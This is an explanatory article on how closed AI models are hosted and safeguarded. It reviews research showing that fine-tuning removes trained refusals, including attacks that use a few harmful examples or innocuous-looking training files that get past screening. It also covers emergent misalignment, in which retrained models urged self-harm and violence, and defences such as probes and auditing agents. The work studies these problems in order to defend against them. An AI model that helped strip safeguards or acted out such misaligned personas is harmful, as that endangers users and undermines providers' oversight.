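# Fine-tuning, partner hosting and on-premises deployment of closed AI models

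## What closed access is, and what it means to hold a model

A closed AI model is one whose developer keeps the model's weights and sells only the use of them. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who can read them can copy and run the model. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models are closed. A customer sends text to a computer that the developer or a partner operates, and gets text back. Developers of open-weight models, such as Meta with Llama 3.1 or the Chinese company DeepSeek, publish the weights for anyone to download.

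The line between open and closed models is not sharp. Developers of closed models have let customers fine-tune them, licensed cloud companies to run copies, and supplied copies to governments. Since 2025, some have also installed closed models in customers' own data centres. Each arrangement gives an outside party some hold on the model, but the kind of hold varies considerably.

### Weights and queries

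A language model generates text through a long calculation. Software splits the input text into short fragments (tokens), turns each into a list of numbers, and combines those numbers with the model's weights through many successive layers to produce a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Training, the process that sets the weights, takes an enormous amount of computing and produces a file that contains the model.

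Such files are large but manageable. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) worked out what it takes to run Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights. It fills 405 gigabytes of memory at one byte per weight and 810 gigabytes in its original two-byte format, which would fit on an ordinary one-terabyte disk. Running the smaller version takes at least eight of Nvidia's H100 processors, which cost about $200,000 before servers, an amount a mid-sized company could afford. There were no such figures for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because their developers host them and do not publish the cost. Today's closed models may well need more hardware than Llama 3.1 405B.

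Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) describes model weights as both information, which people can inspect, copy and share, and a tool, which does useful work on the right computer. A developer who hands over the weights loses control of the tool, because the developer can't take them back and recipients can share them further. Releasing only part of a model works poorly. When Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT gave offensive answers, they published the model without the last piece of code that produces text. Users who wanted the full model could find substitute code online, and everyone else had a model they couldn't use. Closed access lets customers use the tool while the developer keeps the weights.

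The weights of a closed model stay with the provider, so the customer's text has to travel to it. The customer's software sends a prompt over the internet to an application programming interface (API), an address at which the provider's machines accept requests from other programs, along with a key that identifies the account. The prompt is encrypted in transit, and the provider's machines decrypt it on arrival because the model cannot calculate with encrypted text. Those machines, which have the weights loaded in their processors' memory, run the calculation, return the answer token by token and bill the account. They then store the prompt and answer for some period, or delete them at once if the customer has an arrangement for zero data retention.

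### Four layers of safeguards

Because every request passes through the provider's machines, the provider can put safeguards around the model as well as inside it. The four main layers are refusals trained into the model, filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring across many requests, and action against accounts. Trained refusals and filters that are installed alongside the model and left running work even when neither the developer nor a host sees the traffic. Monitoring and action against accounts require someone to see the traffic, usually the developer or a host.

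Developers build in refusals by training a model to decline certain requests, then training it further against prompts designed to get round those refusals. The effect can be large. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, released in September 2026, refused 91.5% of a fixed set of hostile cybersecurity prompts, against 59.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison somewhat favours Astra because the prompts came from attacks on earlier models. Trained refusals are part of the weights, so they remain in place even when the model runs on a machine with no outside connection. Retraining can also remove them. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O’Brien and colleagues (2026) counted thousands of open-weight text models that had been fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, and concluded that enough fine-tuning on enough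 data can undo the safeguards of any model.

Filters are separate programs that run beside the model. For Astra, a fast classifier scans conversations for content related to biological, chemical or cyber risks and passes what it flags to a slower reasoning model, which blocks answers in prohibited categories. In higher-risk uses, another classifier monitors the model's internal activity while it writes and can pause the answer for a check. A filter needs to read each request only briefly, so the text can be deleted afterwards. But whoever controls the machines can choose not to run the filter. Casper and colleagues call external filters trivial to disable for anyone who has the model itself.

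Monitoring across requests looks for patterns that no single request shows. An attacker can divide a harmful project into steps that each look permissible and spread them over several sessions and accounts. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that checking each interaction separately and then discarding it is not enough to catch this, and that the provider has to keep the traffic for a while and compare it over time. For that reason, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* has, since 9 June 2026, required prompts and answers from its most capable models to be stored for 30 days. The rule applies even to business customers who previously had zero data retention, though some of them are eligible for an exemption. This layer is therefore the most demanding for customers, who must let somebody store what they type.

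The fourth layer is enforcement against users. For accounts that cross its risk thresholds, OpenAI lists steps from extra monitoring and stricter blocking to suspension or a ban. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, trained staff assess flagged accounts in context because automated systems can misjudge a single signal. Enforcement works only if requests come from identifiable accounts and the provider can cut them off. If an app serves thousands of people through one API account, OpenAI can act against a single user only when the app passes along an identifier for each of them.

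Outsiders can't easily judge how well the layers work together. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), from a panel chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that sophisticated attackers could still get past safeguards about half the time with ten attempts. Results for the newest systems look better. Four outside firms that tested Astra's safeguards found no bypass serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria, although OpenAI found new bypasses in its own searches and then addressed them. These tests covered models on machines that the developer controls, with all the layers running, so they give little evidence of how the same weights would behave elsewhere.

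### The argument for few hands

The best-known argument for keeping some capabilities in few hands is about technology in general. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 paper by Nick Bostrom, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. A nuclear bomb that anyone could make from glass, metal and a battery might have been one. The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic" condition, in which states cannot reliably stop individuals, nobody can reliably solve global coordination problems, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis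 is true. One partial remedy he suggests is to restrict access. For example, a few closely monitored providers could sell DNA synthesis as a service, so that not everyone could buy a synthesis machine. A closed model behind an API is much the same arrangement for software. Bostrom adds that restriction is useless once the ingredients are everywhere. The *International AI Safety Report* put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones, so for many capabilities closed access probably does little more than delay wider availability.

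The main objection to restricting access is that it concentrates power in whoever sets the restrictions. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced cyber capabilities, and offered it only to selected institutions and companies. Tanabe (2026), in *Why Is Cutting-Edge AI Not Made Available to the General Public?*, saw this as a possible two-tier system of access to AI. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that gated releases and export controls may consolidate power in a few companies and US agencies while the weak computer systems that make AI-enabled attacks dangerous go unrepaired. Commercial motives are a further complication. A letter to readers, *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, accepts Anthropic's limits on hacking and bioweapons in Claude Fable 5 but objects that the company also restricted the model's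 use for building competing language models. Shevlane had already answered the general objection. He argued that governments or independent bodies could set the rules of access, and that giving everyone a technology lets each person use it but gives them no say over how others do. For example, an employee cannot turn a workplace surveillance system on the boss. The second point is a good one, but the first depends on outside rules that nobody has yet written and enforced, and in the Mythos case Anthropic itself decided to limit access.

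Bostrom's reasoning also gives a rough idea of how much the number of people with access matters. He supposes that nobody can know in advance how many ill-intentioned people it would take for a dangerous technology to cause devastation, and spreads his uncertainty evenly over several orders of magnitude. Halving the number of such people then lowers the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. If the range is five orders of magnitude, for example, a halving covers 0.3 of one (the logarithm of 2), or 6 per cent of the range. If the ill-intentioned are a fixed share of those with access, the same holds for access. Cutting it from a million people to a hundred would cover four orders of magnitude, while cutting it from a hundred to fifty would cover only 0.3.

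### Five ways of holding a model

How many parties hold a model depends on what counts as holding it, and the idea that access comes in degrees is older than the current products. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels: fully closed, staged release, hosted access (such as through a web page), API access, downloadable weights, and fully open systems that include the training data. Shevlane's term "structured access" means a controlled, arm's-length interaction between a user and a model. He distinguished controls on use, which determine who may do what, from controls on modification and reproduction, which stop a user from altering or rebuilding the model to escape the controls on use. He thought both kinds suit cloud services much better than software on a user's own hardware, where he called applying them "an uphill struggle".

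These schemes mostly describe what a developer offers. But several organisations can have the same model at once on different terms, and then it is more useful to ask what each of them can do. There are five abilities to distinguish.

1. Reading and copying the weights. A party with this ability can move the model elsewhere, run it without filters, retrain it or give it away, and no later decision by the developer reaches the copy.
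2. Running the machines that the weights sit on. A host controls the hardware, the network and usually the logs. On ordinary hardware the weights lie readable in memory, so a host's most privileged engineers could in principle copy them, whatever the contract says. Confidential computing, hardware that keeps memory encrypted even from the machine's operator, can narrow that opening.
3. Having the machines on one's own site without being able to read the weights. This is a sealed installation, and it rests on encryption and on keys that the customer never gets.
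4. Retraining the model. The customer typically uploads examples, the provider runs the training and serves the altered version, and the customer never sees a single weight.
5. Querying the model, with or without monitoring. Most people who use AI have only this.

The list does not rank forms of access by how much control they give the customer. A customer with a fine-tuning account doesn't run the model on its own machines but can still change how it behaves, perhaps more than a company with a sealed installation on its premises can. Customers who only query a model can also get different results depending on its safeguards. OpenAI gives vetted security professionals a more permissive configuration of Astra. In OpenAI's tests, the same model completed 2.4% of tasks that asked for a proof-of-concept exploit (code showing that a software flaw can be used in an attack) under the ordinary safeguards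 and 92% under the permissive ones.

### One model, four holders

Four organisations might each have the same closed model in some sense: its developer, a cloud company that hosts it, a bank with a sealed installation, and a small firm with an ordinary API account.

| | Developer | Cloud host | Bank | API customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can read and copy the weights | Yes | Depends on encryption and who holds the keys | No, while the seal holds | No |
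| Runs the machines | Yes, for its own service | Yes | Partly: it houses and powers them | No |
| Has the machines on site but cannot read the weights | No, it can read them | Only with confidential computing | Yes | No |
| Can retrain the model | Yes | Only if the developer allows it | Only if the developer allows it | Only if the developer sells fine-tuning |
| Can query the model | Yes | Yes | Yes, and the logs can stay on site | Yes, usually with monitoring |

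These differences matter when someone misuses the model. Suppose a thief with a stolen login uses it to prepare a break-in at another company, through many small requests that each look harmless. If the login belongs to the small firm, the developer's monitoring can connect the requests, provided the developer has kept them, and the developer can close the account. If the thief comes in through the cloud host, the host may hold the records. Under Anthropic's retention rules for Claude on Amazon's Bedrock service and on Google's cloud, for example, stored prompts and answers stay with the cloud provider. At the bank, the trained refusals still work, and so do any filters that came with the installation. But if the logs stay on site, only the bank's own security staff can notice the pattern. The developer could let a time-limited licence lapse, but that would shut out the bank's honest users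 along with the thief.

How many organisations or people hold this model depends on which ability counts as holding it. One organisation can certainly copy the weights, and the cloud host perhaps can too. Three organisations have the weights on machines in buildings they control. If the API is open to the public, anyone who signs up can query the model.

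## Experiments on what fine-tuning does to safeguards

A customer who fine-tunes a closed model changes its weights without seeing them, and the model's trained refusals are stored in those weights. Since 2023 researchers have measured how well refusals survive fine-tuning, mostly on OpenAI's fine-tuning service and on small open-weight models. They have found that refusals are easy to remove and that customers can also weaken them by accident. Defences have reduced the problem but not solved it.

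### How a fine-tuning service works

The customer writes a file of example inputs, each paired with the answer the model should give, and uploads it with a few settings, such as the number of epochs (training passes through the file). The provider's classifiers scan the file, and the provider rejects it if they flag too much, according to *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025). Otherwise the provider trains a copy of the model and may test whether the finished copy still refuses harmful requests. The provider then hosts the copy and gives the customer a new address for requests. Because training and hosting both happen on the provider's machines, the provider is entirely responsible for keeping the new model safe, as *Surgery* (2026) points out.

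Customers fine-tune models for ordinary reasons. Some need a fixed output format or better results in a specialised field such as protein research. Others train a cheap model on the answers of a more capable one, which gives the cheap model some of the other's ability. In a variant called reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies tasks and a way of grading answers, and training rewards answers that score well.

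Of the four layers of safeguards, fine-tuning changes only the trained refusals. Fine-tuners cannot change the provider's filters or its power to suspend accounts unless they also control the platform, according to *Beyond Training* (2026). Most of the experiments therefore measure the loss of trained refusals, and the studies only partly show how much harmful text would get past a provider's other layers.

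### Why a few examples are enough

Training adjusts the weights so that the customer's answers become more probable. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write this as a search for the change in weights, Δθ, that minimises

−Σᵢ log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

Here θ stands for the existing weights, and sᵢ, uᵢ and aᵢ are the standing instructions, the user's message and the desired answer in example i. The changed model gives the desired answer probability p. An answer with a probability of 1% adds 4.6 to the sum and one with a probability of 90% adds only 0.1, so training pushes hardest on answers that the model was unlikely to give. The sum covers only the customer's examples, so no term rewards the model for continuing to refuse requests that the file doesn't mention.

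Refusals are vulnerable to fine-tuning because safety training comes late and changes the model fairly little. A model learns most of what it knows, including about dangerous subjects, from the text used in its first stage of training. Safety training then teaches it to decline certain requests but leaves most of that knowledge in place. Further training that makes the model more compliant can bring the knowledge back into use without adding to it.

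Qi and colleagues tested how fine-tuning affects the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's own service, and of Llama-2-7b-Chat, a small model that Meta had published. They trained each model for five epochs on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. They then gave each model 330 other harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 categories that OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share that received a 5. Training on ten examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8% and cost less than $0.20. Llama-2's rate rose from 0.3% to 50.0% with ten examples and to 80.3% with fifty.

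Ten examples cannot teach a model eleven subjects, and the researchers made sure that the training and test requests did not overlap, so the models must already have known most of what they wrote. Fine-tuning Llama-2 on ten examples took only five updates of the weights, whereas developers use thousands or millions of examples in safety training. Qi and colleagues concluded that safety training makes relatively surface-level changes.

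The figures measure how often a model complied, not how much its answers helped. Qi and colleagues called their assessment of harm "somewhat conceptual" and said that experts in each subject would be needed to judge how realistic and practical the answers were. They checked that the retrained models still performed well on ordinary tasks, so the training had not simply broken them. But GPT-3.5 Turbo was not OpenAI's strongest model even then, since the researchers used GPT-4 to grade the answers. Its help with a serious crime was probably little more useful than a search engine's. A stronger model that lost its refusals in the same way would presumably give better help, but this experiment did not measure how much better.

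As far as the researchers knew, their fine-tuning jobs did not trigger any of OpenAI's safety measures. They told OpenAI about their results before publishing and warned that the company might close the gaps they had used. The results therefore describe the service as it was in 2023.

### What harmless training data does

Most customers of a fine-tuning service do not want to remove refusals. Qi and colleagues also trained both models for one epoch on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used public datasets of ordinary instructions and helpful answers. The table shows these results beside those for the harmful examples.

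| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, harmfulness rate before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% to 88.8% | 0.3% to 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% to 91.8% | 0.3% to 80.0% |
| Alpaca (harmless) | 5.5% to 31.8% | 0.3% to 16.1% |
| Dolly (harmless) | 4.5% to 23.9% | 0.6% to 12.1% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own standing instructions, which the researchers also used in testing. Harmless training reduced safety much less, but it did so in every case they tried. Refusals in areas such as malware, fraud and political campaigning weakened more than others, perhaps because the original safety training had covered them less well. Faster training settings made the loss of safety worse, but more epochs did not always.

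Qi and colleagues suggest two reasons why fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken safeguards. A network that trains on new material tends to forget some of what it learned before. Being helpful also conflicts with being harmless, and a file of only helpful answers pushes the model toward helpfulness. As an example of the danger, they describe a company that builds a chatbot for high-school students and trusts the original model's safety training to carry over. This risk is closer to what typical customers face than the deliberate attacks are, but the experiments used general-purpose datasets, Alpaca and Dolly, and a company's own file might do more or less damage.

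Providers can partly restore safeguards by adding their own examples of refusals to every customer's fine-tuning file. When Qi and colleagues mixed 100 such examples with the 100 harmful ones, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate fell from 91.8% to 23.0%. With the Alpaca dataset, adding 500 refusals lowered the rate from 31.8% to 19.7%, and adding 1,000 did no better. In both cases, the rate stayed higher than it had been before fine-tuning.

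### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on insecure code made it behave badly on subjects unrelated to code. The training data paired programming requests with code that contained security flaws, which the answers did not mention. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the retrained model told users to electrocute themselves, proposed violence as a way to make quick money and argued for the eradication of humanity. Betley's group called this emergent misalignment. *Nature* published their journal version, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, in January 2026.

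According to the summary in *Follow the Gradient* (2026), models trained on secure code did not change in this way, and neither did models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for a class or similar educational purpose. If insecure code alone were the cause, the educational version should have had the same effect. The model appears to learn something about the kind of assistant that would give flawed code to an unsuspecting user.

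Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced and extended the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They generated 6,000 requests in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. For each request they produced a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one, then trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set. They tested the copies with 44 open-ended questions and counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent towards people or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Every set of wrong answers produced broad misalignment, and no set of correct answers did. A copy trained on bad car advice, asked for quick ways to make money, suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong advice, which is harder to catch by reading the training files, had a slightly stronger effect than obviously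 wrong advice.

The effect also appeared with reinforcement fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before answering, with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers. A grade contains far less information than a written answer, yet the model still became broadly misaligned in many of the fields. Its reasoning sometimes referred to a different character, such as a "bad boy" persona, whereas the original model's reasoning often said that it was ChatGPT.

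These files were artificial. Real customers' data contain mistakes but are rarely all wrong. Wang and colleagues tested mixtures of good and bad data and found mild misalignment when a quarter of the health advice was wrong, but for code only when three quarters of the answers were insecure. Training on text written by people produced broad misalignment only if the model had also become slightly incoherent or had been slightly misaligned to begin with. An ordinary customer's model is thus much more likely to lose some refusals than to become malicious.

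#### Explanations

To find out what fine-tuning had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, many of which people can interpret. They ranked about 2.1 million features by how much their activity had grown after fine-tuning, then artificially strengthened or weakened each of 1,000 candidates. Ten of these had the most control over misaligned behaviour. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, normally responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misaligned behaviour in fine-tuned copies.

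Their explanation is that a model learns many characters in its first stage of training, including some villains. Flawed answers are more likely to come from a villain, so the easiest way for fine-tuning to make them probable is to strengthen the villain. This also changes the model's answers on other subjects, such as bank robbery. Later work on other models fits this explanation. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models, raised misalignment to as much as 62% by strengthening single features, and traced the features to web documents about villainous characters and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) located the persona in a model before any fine-tuning, which is better evidence of a cause than finding it in a model that is already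 misaligned.

In *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jeremiah Giordani set out to show a rival account, that training on insecure code simply wears away the alignment that earlier training had put in. He compared the raw version of a programming model with the version trained to follow instructions and the version retrained on insecure code. Wang and colleagues found evidence against a simple version of this idea. They repeated their experiments on a GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary one. That model had still learned to act as a helpful assistant, though, so it had some good behaviour to lose. Domingues and colleagues call the question contested, because each camp has used its own mix of data, models and training methods, and nobody has tested the accounts against each other under the same conditions.

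#### How general the effect is

Domingues and colleagues tried to make the measurements comparable. They trained eight open-weight models on each of thirteen datasets known to cause the effect, then tested the resulting 104 models for eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, discrimination and help with chemical or biological weapons. Their score divides each increase in bad behaviour by the largest increase possible. If a model behaved badly in 50% of cases before training and 70% after, the increase is 20 points out of a possible 50, and the score is 0.4.

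Average scores ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with no clear relation to size. The two newest models scored lowest, which might suggest that developers are getting better at preventing the effect. But Qwen3.8-27B's near-zero score could be an artefact, because the model has an unusual design and the training method changed only part of it. Ministral also lost general ability, which may have inflated its score. Help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons rose least, with no model scoring above 0.176.

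The benchmark also casts doubt on the usual measure of emergent misalignment, a single rate based on a model's answers to eight questions from the original work. Models trained on insecure code averaged 0.00 on that test, although their discrimination scores had risen by 0.18. Pairs of retrained models with identical rates typically differed by 0.28 in at least one behaviour. Published rates therefore show fairly well how much a model has changed overall, but they are a poor guide to how it will misbehave. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once and used other models as judges, so small differences between models mean little.

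#### Repairing a misaligned model

A small amount of further fine-tuning appears to reverse most emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o copy trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it further on secure code. About 120 examples brought misalignment down to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice, though unrelated to the original fault, worked nearly as well. On a broader set of tests, however, some bad behaviours stayed above their original level.

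Later results make that repair look less complete. Jan Dubiński and colleagues, in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), studied three common fixes: diluting the bad data with good data, training the model afterwards on helpful and honest answers, and inoculation prompting. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction during training that asks for the bad behaviour, so that the model does not come to treat it as normal. After each fix, models could pass standard evaluations and still behave as badly as before when a prompt contained certain cues, which were hard to predict. A provider that tests a repaired model with a fixed list of questions could easily miss this.

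### The limits of screening training data

The most obvious defence is to screen out harmful files before training. In 2023, moderation tools did this poorly even when the material was openly harmful. Qi and colleagues ran three of them on their 100 harmful examples. OpenAI's tool flagged 17% of the requests and 21% of the answers, and the other two did about as badly or worse. GPT-4, told to apply the usage policies, flagged all 100 examples. So a provider willing to spend more on screening can catch crude attempts.

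Subtler training files are harder to stop. Qi and colleagues wrote ten examples with no openly harmful content, and none of the screens, including GPT-4, flagged them. Training on these examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from zero to 87.3%. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) later assembled eight kinds of harmful fine-tuning that got past basic content moderation on OpenAI's service, using models up to GPT-4.1. Google and Anthropic have also offered fine-tuning, but Egler and colleagues did not test their services.

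Davies, Winsor and colleagues, in *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs*, argue that "pointwise" detection, in which a classifier judges each training example or each later answer separately, cannot succeed however good the classifier becomes. Their reasoning is roughly that a useful service has to accept the examples that honest customers upload, so a screen that looks at one example at a time must pass any example an honest customer might plausibly have written. But a model learns from the whole file, including patterns that run across many examples and are invisible in any one of them. A file made up entirely of acceptable examples could therefore teach the model something the provider would never allow. A screen strict enough to stop that file would also turn away honest customers.

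The researchers tested the argument on OpenAI's service. Their training files contained only unsuspicious examples, yet the retrained models answered harmful multiple-choice questions. The files also got past a stronger monitor that the researchers had built, which had caught other attacks. Picking the right option is a much narrower ability than writing usable instructions, so the experiment is better evidence for the principle than for a practical danger.

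The argument does not rule out other defences. The conference version, *Fundamental Limitations in Pointwise Defences of LLM Finetuning APIs*, recommends work on defences that compare many examples with one another. Like monitoring across requests, these defences require the provider to examine a customer's data as a whole.

### Monitors inside the model and audits of the result

Even if a harmful training file gets through, the provider can still monitor the retrained model, for example by reading its internal activity. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* describes a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's activity at the last fragment of the input and returns a probability that the exchange is harmful. The probe was tested on seven models fine-tuned to handle disguised harmful requests and on six harmless fine-tuned models. It detected over 99% of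 the harmful cases, including those with disguises absent from the probe's training data.

The probe beat the two alternatives the researchers tried, which were a separate, unmodified model that read the inputs and the retrained model itself, asked to judge its own inputs. The second has a weakness, since whoever wrote the training file also helped shape the model doing the judging. A probe adds very little computation, and its success across different fine-tuned copies suggests that retraining leaves much of the model's internal workings intact. But its false alarm rate ranged from low to moderate, and the researchers built it for one family of attacks. They had not trained it on the kind that Davies and colleagues describe and left that test to future work.

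Another approach is to audit the fine-tuned model before the customer can use it. Egler and colleagues used an AI agent based on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 for this. The agent could read the training file, question both the original and the fine-tuned model, run code, and test the model with a standard set of harmful requests, adapted to what it found in the file. It then assigned a risk score from 0 to 10. The researchers ran 20 audits on each of 13 fine-tuned OpenAI models, eight harmful and five harmless.

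With all its tools, the agent caught 56.2% of the harmful cases at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Questioning the models without seeing the file caught only 1.4%, because some of them behave well until someone asks in the particular way their training prepared them for. Reading the file alone caught 23.1%. In another version with fewer tools, one agent reviewed ten separate audits and caught 49.4% with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single audit with the same tools.

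These rates are too low for the audit to serve as a gate by itself, as Egler and colleagues acknowledge. The 1% false-alarm rate is also uncertain, because it comes from a single false alarm in 100 audits of harmless models. Harmful jobs are presumably rare among real customers, so even a low false-alarm rate could produce many more false alarms than catches. If one job in a thousand were malicious, then out of 100,000 jobs the agent would catch about 56 of the 100 malicious ones and flag about 1,000 honest ones, or roughly 18 false alarms for every real catch. Nobody has published the true proportion of malicious jobs, and experiments in which researchers write all the attacks cannot measure it.

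Some of the false alarms were arguably correct. One harmless job trained a model on Kashmiri, a language with little training text, and afterwards the model occasionally answered harmful requests, though not very coherently or helpfully. The researchers do not settle whether a provider should block a customer who has done nothing wrong because the resulting model is a little less safe.

### Training meant to make refusals durable

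Screens, probes and audits would matter less if refusals could survive further training. A 2026 survey, *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, sorts defences against harmful fine-tuning by whether they act before, during or after it. Mixing refusals into a customer's training file is a defence during fine-tuning. Defences after fine-tuning include methods that find and remove the weights most responsible for harmful answers. Defences before fine-tuning are the most ambitious, because the developer applies them once and hopes they hold whatever happens afterwards.

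Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) reviewed fifteen methods of this kind in *A Few Steps Further* and found two basic strategies. In the first, which they call anchoring, the developer tries to make training on harmful examples ineffective. Vaccine, for instance, trains the model to refuse while disturbing its internal activity, so that the refusals can withstand later disturbance. Booster simulates one step of harmful training and penalises the model for how much it learns from that step. In the second strategy, self-destruction, the developer lets harmful training succeed but arranges for it to ruin the model's general ability. CTRAP, for example, simulates a harmful step and then trains the resulting model to answer ordinary conversation with an error message.

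The researchers then tested six of the fifteen defenses on four open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion weights each. They trained every defended model on the same 9,000 harmful examples for three epochs at three learning rates (which set the size of each adjustment to the weights), for a total of 72 runs. For comparison, they trained undefended copies the same way. They measured each model at 21 points during training, using a judge that scores answers from 0 to 1 by how useful they are for the harmful request. They also gave each model 600 general questions to see whether it was still competent.

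All 72 defended runs ended with a more harmful model than at release. Harmfulness rose by 0.372 on average, ranging from 0.022 to 0.520. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended one at 0.528, so the defences made almost no difference there. In most runs, harmfulness rose within the first epoch, at about the same stage as in the undefended model.

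The count of 72 out of 72 makes the defences look somewhat more uniform than they were, since it includes rises in harmfulness as small as 0.022. One method, VAA, kept Zephyr-7B's harmfulness score at or below 0.069 throughout, but the defended model answered only 42.5% of general questions correctly before the attack, compared with 66.4% for the undefended model. On Qwen3-8B, VAA let harmfulness rise, but competence fell from 45.5% to 25.5%, leaving the attacker with a much less useful model. Vaccine did worst in a sense, because Llama-2's harmfulness score rose from 0.013 to 0.393 while the model got better at general questions.

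Zloczower and colleagues explain that these methods fail because each protects the model against only a limited amount of change, such as one simulated training step or a disturbance of a certain size, and an attacker who keeps training eventually exceeds that limit. The researchers ran each setting once, on a single dataset. Their attacks lasted three epochs, and VAA's success on Zephyr might not hold up against a longer one.

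How far this carries over to closed models depends on who controls the training. The test assumes an attacker who has the weights and can train for as long as they like, whereas the provider of a closed model decides how many epochs to offer and can check the model during training. That control does not fully remove the problem. *Safety Anchor* (2026) models a hosted service in which customers upload a mixture of harmful and harmless examples, and also reports that existing defences collapse when fine-tuning persists. Tests on models this small also don't show how well refusals would hold up in a model like GPT-6 Astra, whose developers have put far more work into refusals. When customers can retrain a closed model, the provider's main advantage is that the result stays on its own machines, where filters and monitoring can keep running after the refusals have weakened.

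## Which closed models customers can still fine-tune

Customers can still fine-tune several closed models in December 2026, but most are more than a year old. OpenAI is closing its service and will accept its last training jobs on 6 January 2027. Microsoft, which runs copies of OpenAI's models on its own cloud, plans to let existing customers continue until at least April. Google, Anthropic and Amazon have also sold some form of tuning.

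| Developer | Models | Where customers tune them | Latest known terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini | OpenAI | Active existing customers, until 6 January 2027 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 family, o4-mini | Microsoft Foundry | Existing customers, until at least April 2027 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | Microsoft Foundry | Approved customers, since May 2026 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Haiku | Amazon Bedrock | On sale in May 2026 |
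| Google | Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 models | Google Vertex AI | On sale in May 2026 |
| Amazon | Nova models | Amazon Bedrock | $100,000 a year, since December 2025 |

### What the developers have sold

By April 2024, thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models on OpenAI's fine-tuning service, according to OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024). OpenAI added GPT-4o to the service later that year and the GPT-4.1 family in 2025. Any paid account could tune GPT-4.1 nano on example answers, but only verified organisations could use reinforcement fine-tuning on o4-mini, as McKay reported in *OpenAI Brings Reinforcement Fine-Tuning and GPT-4.1 Nano Fine-Tuning in the API*.

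GPT-5, released in August 2025, is the newest OpenAI model that customers are known to have fine-tuned. OpenAI's *Introducing AgentKit* (2025) describes a private test of reinforcement fine-tuning on GPT-5 with "dozens of customers" ahead of a wider release, but that release never reached OpenAI's own public service. In May 2026, a customer on OpenAI's developer forum listed only GPT-4.1 variants and o4-mini as tunable (*OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*). OpenAI also confirmed that it would add no models while it wound the service down (Sawers, 2026, *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*), which ruled out the GPT-6 models released in September.

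GPT-5 tuning got further at Microsoft. In spring 2026, Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* listed it as a private preview. On 30 May, Microsoft moved it to "gated GA" (general availability), which appears to mean a finished product with service guarantees, sold only to approved customers.

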